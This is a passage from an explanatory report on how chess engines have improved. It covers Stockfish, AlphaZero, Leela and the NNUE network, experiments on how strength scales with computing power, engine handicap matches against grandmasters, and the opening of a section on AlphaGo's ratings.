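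The memory limit could plausibly have lowered Stockfish 8's rating by tens of points. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish 8 examined about 4 million positions per move for each megabyte of memory. In tests on the *Useful data* page, Stockfish 15.1 lost 67 to 95 rating points at about that ratio. The estimate is rough because those tests used a much later version and unbalanced openings, which widen rating gaps.

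DeepMind answered most of the objections a year later with a 1,000-game match, reported in *Science*. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a lead of about 52 Elo points. The conditions of the first match probably inflated the margin, but they don't explain the victory. The question of equal hardware has no clear answer.

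DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero, so volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on the same principles. Linscott, who had created Fishtest, began the project in 2018. Like AlphaZero, Leela uses a large network to suggest moves, score positions and guide a tree search. It learned from self-play games that volunteers generated on their own graphics cards. By January 2019 it could beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, according to *Stockfish (chess)*, so AlphaZero's result did not depend on DeepMind's code or resources.

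Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, by its developers' measurements, and still used a handwritten evaluation function. AlphaZero's lead in the two matches equaled one or two years of Stockfish's usual progress. AlphaZero's main effect on chess engines came later, when engines of the older kind, like Stockfish, adopted learned evaluation.

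### NNUE: a network fast enough for alpha-beta

An evaluation function for alpha-beta must be extremely fast, because the search calls it millions of times a second. AlphaZero's network was far too slow for this. Shogi programmers solved the problem with NNUE, a small network that takes little computation to update after each move. One of them, known as Nodchip, put it into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

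The inputs to the first Stockfish networks were true-or-false facts about the board. Each fact combines the square of one side's king with the type and square of another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on e5". There are 64 king squares, ten types of other piece (five in each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 possible facts. At most 30 can be true at once, because there are only 30 pieces besides the kings.

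Each fact has its own list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for all the facts that are true. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the engine subtracts one list and adds another instead of adding up 30 lists. If the king moves, all the facts for that side change, and the engine has to recalculate that side's sum. The engine keeps one sum from each side's point of view, and a few much smaller layers turn the two sums into a score.

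When developers disabled the shortcut in a 2023 version of Stockfish, the program's speed fell by 46%, from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million. *Useful data* estimates the resulting loss in playing strength at about 68 Elo points.

To train the network, developers had Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth and record its scores. The network then learned to predict those scores directly from the board, without the search that the old evaluation function needed to produce them.

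Even with the shortcut, Stockfish with NNUE searched at about half its former speed, but it was much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of 93 points in 60,000 fast games on one thread and 89 points in 40,000 slower games on eight threads. Later in August 2020, developers began using the network only in positions where material was fairly even and the faster handwritten function elsewhere. This added about 20 points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. By the end of the month, the development version led Stockfish 11 by 130 points in 49,862 games, according to a result Jouni Uski posted in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*. Stockfish 12 came out days later with NNUE on by default.

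### What developers changed after Stockfish 12

The main change to training was to use better evaluations of positions. Beginning with version 14, in 2021, developers trained the network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela, along with billions evaluated by Stockfish, according to Stockfish's release notes. Leela's large network is slow but evaluates positions well. By learning to match its scores, Stockfish's small network could gain some of that accuracy and still run quickly on an ordinary processor. Version 18 used more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19, developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions, by then hundreds of billions.

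As the network improved, the handwritten function became useless. It was about 250 points weaker when developers removed it from the code in August 2023, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it. That version also added a second, smaller network to quickly score positions in which one side was clearly winning. Developers removed the small network in version 19 because it performed poorly in some positions.

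The network also made stored endgame knowledge less valuable. Precomputed tables give engines the correct result of any position with up to six pieces. In *Useful data*'s fast-game tests, these tables added 16 points to Stockfish 11's rating, 7 to Stockfish 12's and fewer than 3 to Stockfish 15's.

Stockfish 18 added threat inputs to its network. Each one records that one piece attacks another, such as "a white bishop on b5 attacks a black knight on c6". The earlier network had to work out such relations from the positions of individual pieces. Three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, adopted the idea first, and adapting it for Stockfish took more than half a year.

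The extra inputs slow the program down, so they help more when it has more time. The gain is about 2 points in fast games, 4 in slower ones and 7 in the longest test, calculated from the game counts in *Stockfish TI is coming*. These tests stop when the results look good, so the figures are probably a little high. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, so the extra inputs, its most prominent new feature, initially supplied only a small part of the improvement. Another part came from correction history, a record of where the network's scores differed from what the search later found. The program uses it to adjust the scores of similar positions during the same search.

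Version 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added features that describe pairs of pawns. It also introduced quantization-aware training. Stockfish stores the network's weights as small whole numbers to save time, and rounding them after training makes the scores slightly less accurate. Quantization-aware training imitates the rounding from the start, so the weights can adjust to it. Stockfish's developers did not publish separate gains for these changes.

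### Jumps or small steps

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rated successive versions of Stockfish on one type of processor, so the gains in the table below come from software alone. Each side had the listed time for the whole game, plus a small addition for each move.

| Step | Release of the newer version | Gain, 8-second games | Gain, 60-second games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | February 2018 | 51 | 10 |
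| 9 to 10 | November 2018 | 46 | 33 |
| 10 to 11 | January 2020 | 29 | 61 |
| 11 to 12 (NNUE) | September 2020 | 168 | 105 |
| 12 to 13 | February 2021 | 37 | 46 |
| 13 to 14 | July 2021 | 46 | 22 |
| 14 to 15 | April 2022 | 52 | 49 |
| 15 to 16 | June 2023 | 54 | 2 |
| 16 to 17 | September 2024 | 7 | 10 |
| 17 to 18 | January 2026 | 31 | 10 |

The step to NNUE is the largest in both columns but accounts for only about 30% of the total gain in each. The rest came from steps of 61 points or less, and most of those releases combined many smaller changes. The low figures for 60-second games since version 15 come from balanced openings and the way BayesElo counts draws, so they are weak evidence that the software has stopped improving.

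Even the NNUE jump took time. NNUE was worth about 90 points when it entered Stockfish and 130 a few weeks later, and by 2023 the handwritten function was 250 points behind. The new design made many improvements possible, and developers found them one at a time. The record also somewhat favours small steps because of how Stockfish is developed. Linscott noted in *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings were optimised for small improvements, and that someone who expected a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

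Human chess knowledge became less important over these years, but it stayed useful for longer than one might expect. The handwritten evaluation function contained ideas that any strong player would recognise, such as king safety, pawn structure and the value of a pair of bishops. Developers were still making Stockfish 11 stronger by refining these terms, fourteen years after engines passed the best humans. They could not have beaten the program, but they could suggest what it should count, and automatic tuning and test games set the weight of each term.

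AlphaZero showed that an engine could do without this human chess knowledge. Stockfish's first NNUE networks still absorbed some of it indirectly, because they were trained on scores from searches that used the handwritten evaluation function. Later networks were trained instead on evaluations from Leela, which had learned through self-play.

People still choose the network's inputs, including threats and pawn pairs, which are familiar ideas to human players. Training determines how much each input is worth. Human games also have a small role in testing. Since version 16.1, Fishtest's games have started from positions in the database of Lichess, a website where millions of people play chess.

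## Experiments that vary computing power and software

Programs, computers and opponents all changed at once in the rating lists. An experiment can hold the program fixed and change only its computing power, or run an old and a new program on the same computer. If reaching the human level itself slows progress, a single program's rating should start rising more slowly with extra computing power around the human record of 2882.

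Computing power can make a program stronger by letting it search further during a game or by producing a better evaluation function during training. Most chess experiments vary the computing power used during games, because that only requires changing the time limit.

### The gain from doubling the search

Ken Thompson ran early tests of this kind in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle. He played Belle in 20-game matches against a copy that looked one half-move further ahead. Looking three half-moves ahead, Belle scored 4 points out of 20 against a copy that looked four ahead. Looking four ahead, it scored 5½ against a copy that looked five ahead.

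*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) reports that searching one half-move deeper added about 200 Elo points on average. If each half-move multiplies the computation by Thompson's factor of 5.5, that is about 81 points per doubling of computing power. The individual results are rough, because a single 20-game match has a standard error of about 90 points. When Thompson extended the tests to nine half-moves, the gains began to shrink above a rating of roughly 2000, almost 900 points below the human record.

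Later testers had much faster computers and could play thousands of games. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had the engine Houdini 3 play against itself, with one side examining twice as many positions per move. He ran about 5,000 games for each of the first five doublings. The ratings in the table are calculated down from an estimated 3200 for the strongest setting, so their overall level is approximate.

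| Positions per move | Estimated rating after the doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 1583 | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 1863 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 2100 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 2308 | 208 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 2487 | 179 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 2643 | 156 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 2779 | 136 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 2913 | 134 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 3028 | 115 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 3121 | 93 |
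| 2 million to 4 million | 3200 | 79 |

The gain from each doubling shrinks smoothly, by an average of 13% each time, from the level of a club player to well above the best humans. The doubling that takes Houdini past the human record adds 134 points, compared with 136 for the one before, so there is no sign of a sudden drop there. If self-play has inflated these gaps by 50%, Houdini passes the human record one doubling earlier.

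Draws make the decline look steeper than it is. Over the first five steps, the share of drawn games rose from 16% to 33%, and the gain fell by 41%. Without draws, the gain still falls by 27%, from 416 points to 305. The side with more computing power won 11 games for each one it lost at the first step, and fewer than 6 at the fifth. Adam Hair found in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the decline for another engine, Gaviota, was also much smaller without draws.

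The gain from each doubling of time also shrinks against a different engine. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos varied Komodo 5's time per move against Houdini 3, which always had one second. Komodo gained 107 Elo points when its time rose from half a second to one second, 93 at the next doubling and 81 at the one after that.

*Doubling of time control*, by the tester fastgm, measured how much a later version, Komodo 9.3, gained from each of eight doublings in time, with 3,000 games per doubling. The shortest games gave each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the longest gave about 43 minutes plus 26 seconds per move. The gain shrank with each doubling, from 144 points to 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51.

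Another poster in that discussion fitted a curve to the results. It levelled off 863 points above the starting strength and implied gains of only 33 points from the next doubling and 20 from the one after. Laskos expected doubling to stop helping at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale. He withdrew such general predictions in 2020, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how a rating program treats draws. By then Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700 on CCRL's blitz list, and later versions beat it.

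### Doubling at the top of the scale

None of these tests included humans. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, tried to connect his results to human ratings through Fruit 2.2.1, an old engine rated 2830 on the Swedish list when run on the hardware of its day. He slowed Fruit down to match that hardware and varied how many positions Stockfish 13 could examine per move, from a single position to 256 million. He ran more than 110,000 games.

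Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, and so presumably the best humans, whereas Deep Blue had examined 200 million positions per second. At the top of Meloni's range, searching more positions added little strength. His figures imply that going from 4 million to 64 million positions per move added about 100 points, or 25 per doubling. He used openings from grandmaster games, which produce many draws between strong engines.

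Stockfish's developers have since measured how much draws matter. In tests listed in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 had one minute per game plus a small increment per move, while Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as much time. Doubling Stockfish 14's time from four minutes to eight had the following effect.

| | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17's lead, 4 minutes for Stockfish 14 | 19 points | 88 points |
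| Stockfish 17's lead, 8 minutes for Stockfish 14 | 7 points | 46 points |
| Value of the doubling | 12 points | 42 points |

About nine in ten game pairs from balanced openings were tied, which hid most of the gain. Stockfish 17's ratio of pairs won to pairs lost fell from ten to one before the doubling to three to one after it.

Engines still make better moves when given twice the time, and much of the difference shows up in games from unbalanced openings. One poster in the March 2026 discussion *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to be worth about 70 points but is now worth almost nothing, which is close to right for balanced openings at long time limits.

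The gain still shrinks with unbalanced openings, but more slowly. Stockfish 14 gained 42 points from the same doubling, compared with 59 in games six times as fast. When the developers gave successive versions 20% more time in five-second games, Stockfish 7 gained about 38 points, while Stockfish 15, which was already more than 600 points stronger, gained only about 25. Draws therefore don't explain the whole decline at the top, as they didn't for Houdini.

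### Old programs on new computers

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared the contributions of hardware and software by playing Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older program needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Good home computers became about eight times faster over those years, and an eightfold increase in computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

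The gap between the two programs was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke put hardware's share of progress at 30–50%. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress. Adding the 189 points gained from hardware to each gap lowers hardware's share of the total to 23–33%. Measured in doublings of computing power, the software improvement was equivalent to five and hardware supplied three, or 38% of the total. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so these figures may not hold for tournament play.

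Hippke had also run the opposite experiment, slowing down a modern program. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 under tournament conditions on a computer from 2020. He repeatedly halved its time and added up the rating points lost. By his estimate, it would still have played at about 3000 on a 1997 home computer and at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz machine sold in 1994. The gain per doubling fell from about 300 points at very low computing power to about 30 after about ten doublings. His figure for the top of the range is uncertain because he played only 100 games there.

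The AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for both kinds of experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he pointed out that programmers design a program for the computers they expect it to run on, so some of what looks like better software is adaptation to faster computers. A new program has less of an advantage on an old machine than on a modern one, so how much progress is credited to hardware and how much to software depends on the machine used for the test.

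Christiano illustrated this with Hippke's curves and the 1995 computer world championship. A modern program would have needed only about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power to win it, while hardware improved by a factor of well over 1,000 in the following decades. By that measure, hardware progress was much more important. But if the target is the level of play in 2015, software looks more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any computer.

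The tests of Stockfish 14 and 17 show the same effect over just three years of development. In games of about 10 seconds, Stockfish 14 needed six times as much time to match Stockfish 17. In games of about a minute, *Useful data* estimates that it needed 16 times as much, extrapolating from the developers' tests, which stopped at eight times with Stockfish 17 still ahead. The newer program makes better use of extra time, so the same software improvement is worth more computing power on a faster machine.

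### Training on more computing power

Researchers can vary the computing power used to train AlphaZero-type programs. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex can be played on boards of any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each of his programs was from perfect play.

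He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages. For each amount of training, he recorded the strongest version. At first these versions played no better than chance. Then their ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 150 per doubling, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

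Jones found that performance rose smoothly on every board. He had been checking for a jump, which might have meant that a program had learned a key idea. He also found that training and search could replace each other. A program trained ten times as much could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of straight line in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They expressed it as a power law:

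γ ∝ C^α, where rating = 400 × log₁₀ γ

Here γ is a player's strength, C is the computing power used in training, and α measures how quickly strength grows with C. If two players' strengths are γ₁ and γ₂, the first should score γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) per game. Multiplying C by ten multiplies γ by 10^α, which adds 400α points to the rating. Neumann and Gros measured an α of 0.55 in both games, so ten times the training compute added 220 points, or 66 per doubling. With ample training, a tenfold increase in network size added about 350 points. In Connect Four, ratings kept rising in a straight line with network size until the programs were within 10 points of a perfect player.

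Neither study measured how well humans play these games. The best humans must rank somewhere between random and perfect play, and the curves don't bend anywhere in that range. But on small boards, strong humans may be close to perfect, in which case a slowdown at the human level would look the same as a slowdown at perfect play.

Progress can also break down for reasons unrelated to the best human level or perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained programs on checkers and on Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. The larger Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since programs trained with different settings became stronger. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same nearly empty boards, so late positions fill much of the training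 data. The largest Oware networks learned these positions well but became worse at the opening, which matters more. If a similar decline began near the best human level, it could be mistaken for a limit set by human ability.

A recent chess experiment shows how that mistake could happen. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-type program from random play in two and a half days, on eight graphics cards rented for $43.20. He then tested it against Stockfish 13 and rated it on Meloni's scale. The program reached 2456 with 100 searches per move, 2925 with 1,000, 3114 with 10,000 and 3251 with 100,000. The tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points, so the gains shrank most just as the program passed the human record.

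Braun's method probably explains part of the drop. At 10,000 or more searches, he ran several searches at once to save time, which makes each one less useful. The ratings are also uncertain because each is based on 100 games. Against a weaker version of Stockfish, the program with 1,000 searches was rated 2823 instead of 2925.

Better evidence comes from a much smaller network that Braun trained to copy the first one. It gained 176 points, rising from 2697 to 2873, when he raised its search from 10,000 to 100,000 searches. The larger network gained 469 points as it passed through the same range of ratings, from a tenfold increase that started at only 100 searches. So the smaller network's returns had fallen a long way before it reached the human record. The drop depends on how much search a program already does and how good its network is, and the human level has no visible effect.

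Further training improved Braun's main program only a little, and it remained about 400 points below the top of Meloni's scale for Stockfish 13. Braun expected that closing the gap would require changes to the training method, such as a larger network or deeper search during self-play.

### Steady progress despite falling returns

Neil Thompson (not the Thompson who designed Belle) and colleagues fitted a straight line to the history of chess programs and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. For Go, the regression gave 246 points per tenfold increase. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure for chess, 200 points per tenfold increase, when planning the hardware to beat Kasparov.

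Across 31 chess programs, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12% understates software's contribution, because programs improved over the same decades as computers and the regression attributes much of the gain from better software to computing power.

This also explains why the historical line is straight even though every experiment with a fixed chess program shows falling returns. Programmers replaced each program long before its performance curve became flat, and each new program could use more computing power than the last, so the straight line runs through points on many different curves. In Jones's experiments, too, every individual training run levelled off, but the best result for each amount of computing power rose in a straight line because larger networks overtook smaller ones.

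Progress per year also depends on how quickly computing power grows. In Thompson and colleagues' data, it grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. If each doubling adds 100 points, that growth adds about 46 points a year, and software would have to add another 4 to keep progress at 50 points a year. If each doubling adds 40 points, the growth adds about 19 points a year, and software would have to add 31. The Swedish list after 2006 fits the second case, since most of its gain of 49 points a year came from software.

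Stockfish's developers needed more and more test games and training positions to find such software gains, so yearly progress could be steady even if returns on both effort and computing power were falling.

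## Chess games in which the engine gives up material

Engines almost never lose to humans when both sides start with equal material, so those games no longer show how much stronger the engines are. If the engine starts without a pawn or a piece, the human wins often enough for the score to help measure the difference.

The score also puts the handicapped engine on the human rating scale. In Jerusalem in November 2025, an engine playing without a rook scored 22 points in 31 games against players with an average rating of 2166. That score of 71% corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points, so the engine's performance rating was 2321. In the mid-1800s, before ratings existed, chess players similarly ranked one another by the handicap each needed against the top players, according to *Rybka vs Meyer* (Kaufman, 2008).

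### From a pawn to a knight

Larry Kaufman joined the team behind Rybka, then the strongest engine, at the start of 2007. One of his goals was for Rybka to give a grandmaster "pawn and move", which means the engine plays Black without its f-pawn. In *The Dzindzi*, he called this a substantial handicap but said it doesn't let a strong player win just by trading pieces, as an extra knight would.

Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest in March 2007 while starting every game a pawn down. In January 2008 it played Joel Benjamin, rated about 2600, with 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. According to the discussion in *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (Banks, 2022), every draw counted as a win for Benjamin, and Rybka still won 6–2. Later that year Rybka 3 beat the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili 2½–1½ while giving him a pawn and the first move. It then beat Eugene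 Meyer, an international master rated 2443, by 3½–½ with 30 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, although Meyer started with an extra pawn and made the first two moves.

Stronger opponents could still win at small odds. Vadim Milov, rated 2705, beat Rybka 3 by 4½–3½ in 2008, according to SonofPearl's *Shock result human beats Rybka*. Rybka gave up a pawn in two of the eight games and a rook for a knight in four.

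In June 2008 Rybka started four games without one of its knights against John Meyer, a FIDE master (two titles below grandmaster) rated 2284, and lost them all. Each side had 30 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. In the discussion *Rybka (without Nb1) vs FM Meyer ended 0-4 (PGN)!* (German, 2008), George Tsavdaris said he thought a good player with an extra knight should beat any engine, and German agreed.

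By the mid-2010s Kaufman was working on the engine Komodo. His *Some handicap results and conclusions* put Komodo's performance rating over the previous two years in the low 1900s when it started without a knight. The standard time limit for its handicap games was 45 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move.

Knight odds have since become the usual test against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the scores against Lenderman and in Komodo Dragon's three matches. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the scores against Navara and Liang. Kaufman reported the scores against Benjamin and Caruana in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and the score against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

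| Date | Engine giving a knight | Opponent | Time limit | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer (2284) | 30+30 | 0 out of 4 |
| April 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon (grandmaster) | 15+10 | 1 out of 6 |
| 2021–2022 | Komodo Dragon | three grandmasters | 15+10 | 7 out of 21 |
| March 2024 | Leela, ordinary network | David Navara (2688) | mostly 3+2 | 3 out of 10 |
| Autumn 2024 | Leela, odds network | Aleksandr Lenderman (about 2500) | 15+10 | 15 out of 18 |
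| December 2024 | Leela, odds network | Awonder Liang (2687) | mostly 3+2 | 9½ out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds network | Joel Benjamin (2473) | 60+30 | 3½ out of 8 |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds network | Fabiano Caruana (world no. 2) | 3+2 | 8½ out of 9 |
| 2025 | Leela, odds network | Hikaru Nakamura (about 2800) | blitz | 14 out of 16 |

Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against Lenderman, who reportedly began playing too fast after ten games.

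Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, so their matches against Leela can be usefully compared. In the games at 3+2, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang nine months later, a difference of about 430 Elo points. The standard error is about 170 points because there were only 16 games in all, but the improvement is clear. The main change was a network trained for odds games. Weak hardware doesn't explain Leela's defeat by Navara, since it ran on four high-end graphics cards in that match.

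### Rook odds and queen for knight

At the end of June 2025, Nakamura played 14 games at 3+2 with an extra rook. He had White in eight of them and still lost 9½–4½, winning two and drawing five.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports on an event held on 29 November 2025, in which Leela started each game without one of its rooks. Its 17 opponents were rated from 1900 to 2463 and played for prize money, awarded for wins and draws. The time control was 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, but Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321 with a standard error of nearly 60 points. That rating may be too low, because 12 of the 17 players were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Against titled players, Leela's performance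 rating was 2417.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players at 3+0 and similar limits, so Kaufman allowed 3+1 (three minutes per player plus one second per move). Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, eventually won the prize, 20–14. International master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32. At 3+1, Leela performed at about 2580 on the FIDE blitz scale.

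A second challenge began on 21 March, with Leela playing without its two knights. The prize was for the first player to reach a winning score with at least ten wins at 3+0. Kaufman expected that winning it would probably take a player of 2700 strength.

### Break-even ratings and the clock

Kaufman estimates that in games at 90+30 (90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move), a human needs a rating of about 2600 to break even with Leela at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. He suggests about 2000 for two-knight odds. At 45+30, humans need about 100 points more at knight and rook odds.

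These are an insider's estimates. By his own account in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman writes Leela's opening book for odds games, tunes its settings, tests new networks and runs the programs on his home computers. Most of the games are public, so the scores are easy to check, but there is little direct evidence for the figure of 2600. Leela's performance rating in Benjamin's match was only about 2430, though its developers improved the search soon afterwards. In Jerusalem it played only two games at knight odds, beating the top-rated international master and a player rated 2081.

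Time limits matter a lot because extra time mainly helps the human. Against Benjamin, Leela examined a fixed 20,000 positions per move, later 30,000, and moved in one or two seconds, while he had an hour. Liang lost six games and drew four with three minutes plus two seconds per move, but won one and drew three at slower time limits.

At rook odds, Leela's performance rating in blitz against players in the world's top 50 was 2909, based on 59 games. Kaufman compared this with the 2321 from Jerusalem and concluded that longer games are worth about 600 Elo points to a human, while he thinks the usual gap is about 500. But Leela performed better against the stronger players in Jerusalem, partly because it allowed early draws by repetition when the opening went badly, and weaker players accepted them. Its 2417 against titled players is only about 490 points below the blitz figure, so odds may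 not increase the benefit of longer games at all.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because humans overlook simple things at that speed, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman agreed that a performance at 3+1 would fall by several hundred rating points at long time limits. He said that strong players are hard to recruit for long games with small prizes, and that cheating is easier to hide in long games.

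### How the odds programs work

An engine that chooses moves by assuming perfect replies plays badly when it is a piece down. It evaluates every line as lost, so it has little basis for choosing a complicated position over a simple one. Engine developers use a setting called contempt to correct this. In its older form, contempt scores a draw below its true value. Kaufman set contempt high in Rybka's match with Eugene Meyer so that Meyer could not easily get a draw.

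Leela's version adjusts its estimates of winning, drawing and losing for an assumed difference in strength. An early configuration in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* set this difference to 450 Elo points. The engine then gives higher scores to positions in which a weaker opponent could go wrong. Sadler (2024) explained in *GM David Navara* that the best move matters much less in such games than keeping up the tension, often by sacrificing more pawns. Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's games. He tried to exchange queens, protect his king and keep the position quiet.

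Contempt worked less well with larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the ordinary network sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if it still had its bishops when it was playing without them. Volunteers therefore trained new networks, starting from an existing strong one. They generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which a Leela network started without a piece against a network trained to imitate human play. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned odds play for one colour and human-like play for the other. Learning both helps the search find moves that humans are likely to answer badly.

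The search itself could still reject traps that might work against a human. Suppose a move sets a trap, and the human can either make a natural capture that loses or find a quiet defence that wins. After examining the position ten times, the search has tried the capture seven times and the defence three times. If it continues normally, it finds that the defence is better, examines little else and rejects the trap.

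*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) described a method that stops updating the opponent's choices at a position after the search has examined it a set number of times. From then on, the search has the opponent make the capture 70% of the time, so the trap still appears to work about 70% of the time. The search still looks for the best moves for its own side. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

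| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The developers added search-contempt in late February 2025, and it raised the programs' ratings against humans online by about 150 points. A later version also uses part of its computation for an ordinary search, to avoid blunders.

### Strength or skill at exploiting mistakes

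One objection to these matches is that they measure how well engines exploit human mistakes as well as how strong they are. Joshi's first column supports this objection. Searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 would make Leela stronger in a level game, but with the larger search it won fewer games at queen odds because it chose moves that guarded against better replies.

After Nakamura's match, another poster made a similar criticism, that the program chose the "trickiest" move over the strongest. Kaufman replied that avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He also said that the odds programs do far better than any normal engine against networks that imitate humans, and probably have a smaller advantage against traditional engines. But most of this testing used opponents trained on human games, so it can't separate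 the two skills.

A 2022 test is better evidence that general strength matters. Stockfish, which had no special training for odds games, started without a knight in 1,000 games against Rybka 2.3.2a and scored 29%. Each side had two minutes plus one second per move. Komodo Dragon, using a special network, scored 37%. Rybka ran on one processor thread, but Kaufman still rated it at about 2825 on the human scale for long games. He wrote that he would never have believed in 2008 that anything could give Rybka a knight, even in blitz.

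Greater general strength explains part of the progress, but specialisation probably accounts for most of the jump in 2024. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by 180 points between the end of 2017 and the end of 2023, much less than the estimated 430 points between the matches with Navara and Liang.

The mistakes that Leela exploits are still real, however it finds the positions that expose them. A top-50 player who loses a blitz game after starting with an extra rook has given away at least a rook's worth of advantage. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess with Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. The best humans therefore play well below the limit of what is possible, at least in blitz.

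### Why a missing knight has no fixed value in Elo points

Kaufman estimated Komodo's full strength by adding the Elo value of a knight handicap to its performance rating at that handicap. He had Komodo play itself at several small handicaps, about 400 games each, and found that one pawn in its evaluation was worth roughly 440 Elo points. Komodo evaluated the loss of a knight at 3.32 pawns, or 1,461 points. Adding that to a performance rating in the low 1900s gave a total of about 3400.

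The sum is valid only if a knight is worth as much to a 1900-rated human as to another Komodo, and it clearly isn't. In 2008 Kaufman, then rated about 2400, estimated that he broke even against players rated 1800 when he started without a knight, and that an 1800 player could give the same odds to someone rated 1400. The knight was worth 600 points in the first case and 400 in the second, because weaker players lose pieces more often. Leela's developers give a much lower figure for its games against humans, about 70 Elo points per pawn's worth of material.

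Against a perfect opponent, the Elo value of a knight has no limit if starting without one loses. Nobody has proved that it does, but engine evaluations leave little doubt. The opponent would then win every game, even if the engine also played perfectly, and a score of zero corresponds to an infinite deficit in the Elo formula.

The largest handicap an engine can give and still win is therefore limited by how often its opponents make mistakes. Engines may still be improving even if the handicaps stop growing, because humans with an extra rook or queen may not make enough mistakes to lose.

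## Go programs since AlphaGo: ratings and handicap stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. Elo ratings and handicap stones both measure the gap between humans and machines, but they seem to give different results.

### The four versions of AlphaGo

In October 2017 DeepMind published ratings for four versions of AlphaGo, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

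| Version | Main result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3739 |
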